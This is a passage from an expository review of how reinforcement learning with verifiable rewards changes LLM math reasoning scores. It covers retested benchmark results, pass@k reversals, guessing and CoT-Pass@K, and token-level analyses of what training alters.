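| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
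| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The paper behind Open-RS3 reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They conclude the same about STILL-3, which seems slightly too harsh for AIME 2024, where its lead is 6.0 points, or 2.6 standard errors. Evaluation noise alone is unlikely to explain that lead. On AIME 2025, however, the lead is only 1.7 points. The researchers suspect that such models have overfitted to AIME 2024, but each year's test has 30 questions, so the choice of questions could also matter. They name DeepScaleR as the only model in this group with robust gains across the tests.

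Gains were much larger when training began from a model without that earlier preparation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.6% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, 77.9% after training with the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe and 83.9% after training with the Open-Reasoner-Zero recipe. The study therefore casts doubt on several small gains over an already capable small model, not on reinforcement learning in general.

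A second, more demanding baseline is the instruction-tuned version of the 7B model, also released by Qwen's developers. It scored 77.1%, almost the same as SimpleRL-Zoo. Hochlehnert and colleagues identify Open-Reasoner-Zero as the only RL-trained model that consistently beat this version, although their table shows it behind on one test, Minerva, scoring 31.6% against 34.9%. With both baselines, readers can judge whether training improved the starting model and whether a user would have been better off with the existing instruction-tuned one.

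### Published scores measured again

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested seven trained models with a common grading program, similar prompts and matched token and sampling settings. Each new score averages 32 attempts per question. Eight of the 14 new scores were lower than the published ones, and six were higher. The table shows half of the 14 comparisons.

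| Model | Test | Published | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0% | 39.3% |
| STILL-3 | AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepScaleR | AIME 2024 | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| DAPO-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3% | 85.7% |

Tu and colleagues caution that some of the published figures used other metrics or settings, so the table mainly shows how sensitive scores are to the test procedure. It also leaves out the starting models' scores, which a reader would need to work out how much each gain shrank. For Open-RS3, Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the starting model too. Open-RS3's published score of 46.7% is 18 points above their score for the starting model, but when they tested both models the same way, the lead was 1 point.

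The paper also notes that a model's overall accuracy can rise because it stops declining to answer. In one comparison of 14-billion-parameter models on factual questions, the number of unanswered questions fell from 1,136 to 103, while accuracy on the questions that both models answered fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. A version trained only on worked solutions changed in nearly the same way, so reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause of these changes.

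The test problems may also have been in a model's training data. When given only the first 80% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025. Its MATH-500 scores both before and after reinforcement learning may therefore depend partly on memorization.

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for papers on RLVR:

- Researchers should give both models the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings, plot accuracy against the number of attempts, and use at least three seeds with a measure of uncertainty.
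- They should report how many questions each model left unanswered, the accuracy on questions that both answered, and how well stated confidence matches accuracy. If a language model does the grading, they should repeat it with different prompts.
- They should check whether the test problems appear in the training data and include at least one test that shows no sign of this.

Three seeds are too few for a 30-question test. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the average score has a standard error of 2.9 points for three seeds and 1.6 for ten. According to the paper, RLVR remains effective on tasks whose answers a program can check, and the standard is meant to establish how large the gains are.

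### One attempt or many

The scores so far are all pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is right. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown. Researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

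where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. They then average over the problems.

A model that is better at k = 1 can be worse at a larger k. Suppose a test has ten problems. The starting model solves eight of them with probability 0.2 per attempt and never solves the other two. The trained model solves five of them with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the other five.

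| Attempts, k | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 5 | 54% | 50% |
| 16 | 78% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found reversals like this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using the same prompts, temperature and number of attempts for both models. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but causes it to lose some rare ones. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised its pass@k at every k.

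The base model does not always overtake the trained one as k grows. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained 32-billion-parameter model kept a higher pass@k than its base model on AIME at every k tested. The same paper found that a higher temperature raises pass@k at large k, so one temperature may not suit both models. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues warn in *Don’t Pass@k* that pass@k gives unstable rankings when there are few samples, and they recommend estimating each model's probability of success with an interval around it.

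The right k depends on how people will use the model. A programmer with good unit tests can generate 100 programs and keep one that passes, so pass@100 is a realistic measure. Someone who asks a question and cannot check the answer needs a high pass@1. For that person, the gain from training is just as valuable even if the starting model has a higher pass@128.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

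With enough attempts, a model can reach the correct answer by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, on which the starting model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts. Picking at random from those 30 answers would succeed 99% of the time in 128 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct answer about 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024.

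*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer, are correct. The paper compares a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025. That advantage was small on MATH-500 and AMC, where the starting model already reasoned correctly within a few attempts, and there was none on Minerva.

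They also explain why a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of answers with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β, and answers with correct reasoning beat it on average by

(1 − p)(α − β)

Suppose the model reasons correctly in 30% of its responses (p = 0.3), and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and faulty reasoning 20% of the time (β = 0.2). The average reward is then 0.41. Correct reasoning earns 0.49 more than that on average and faulty reasoning 0.21 less, so GRPO reinforces correct reasoning even though the program checks only the answer. The argument fails on problems where faulty reasoning produces the right answer more often than correct reasoning does, and it does not guarantee improvement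 on new problems.

Yue and colleagues checked some reasoning by hand to see whether the models had guessed their correct answers. On the hardest problems that each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On hard AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also saw the reversal in programming, where a wrong program seldom passes every test. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain all the reversals, but it could explain much of the one on AIME. The evidence from Wen and colleagues also has a weakness, because another language model judged the reasoning and only some of its verdicts were checked by hand.

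### Which decisions training changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual tokens responsible for a gain from reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, chose the checkpoint using separate validation problems, and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They also had the starting model write answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions.

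| Model or change to the starting model | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% |
| Begins every answer with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Inserts "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Takes the trained model's token where the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the gain. The opening word alone recovered 35%, with no further help from the trained model. A baseline's score can therefore depend heavily on how its answers begin. However, most of the gain came from later choices. Inserting "Wait", a word the trained model often used before checking its work, made results worse when its position was set by a fixed rule.

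At 256 attempts, the starting model solved 61.6% of problems and the trained model 61.4%, while the combination of the two solved 67.5%. The combination's lead is clearer over the trained model than over the starting model, where the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that were not visible in its own pass@256. But the combination runs both models at every token, so equal attempts do not mean equal computation. The two separate models also used different amounts of computation per attempt, since the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the starting model's 3,248. With an equal token budget, the starting model would get about twice as many attempts as the trained model.

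Other work disagrees about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve entirely new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. Training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the starting model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the losses in problems the starting model solves only occasionally, and argues that training should protect those rare successes.

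Yang found very few new abilities in the trained model. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to the trained model's score, after subtracting the points the starting model earned on problems the trained model had failed in all eight. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. Yang therefore sampled more answers and read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed a real difference in only 3.5% of them.

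Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can reach new solutions by becoming more reliable at steps it already knows. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the problem in about 0.08% of attempts, and has only an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90% without teaching the model any new steps, it will solve the problem in 12% of attempts.
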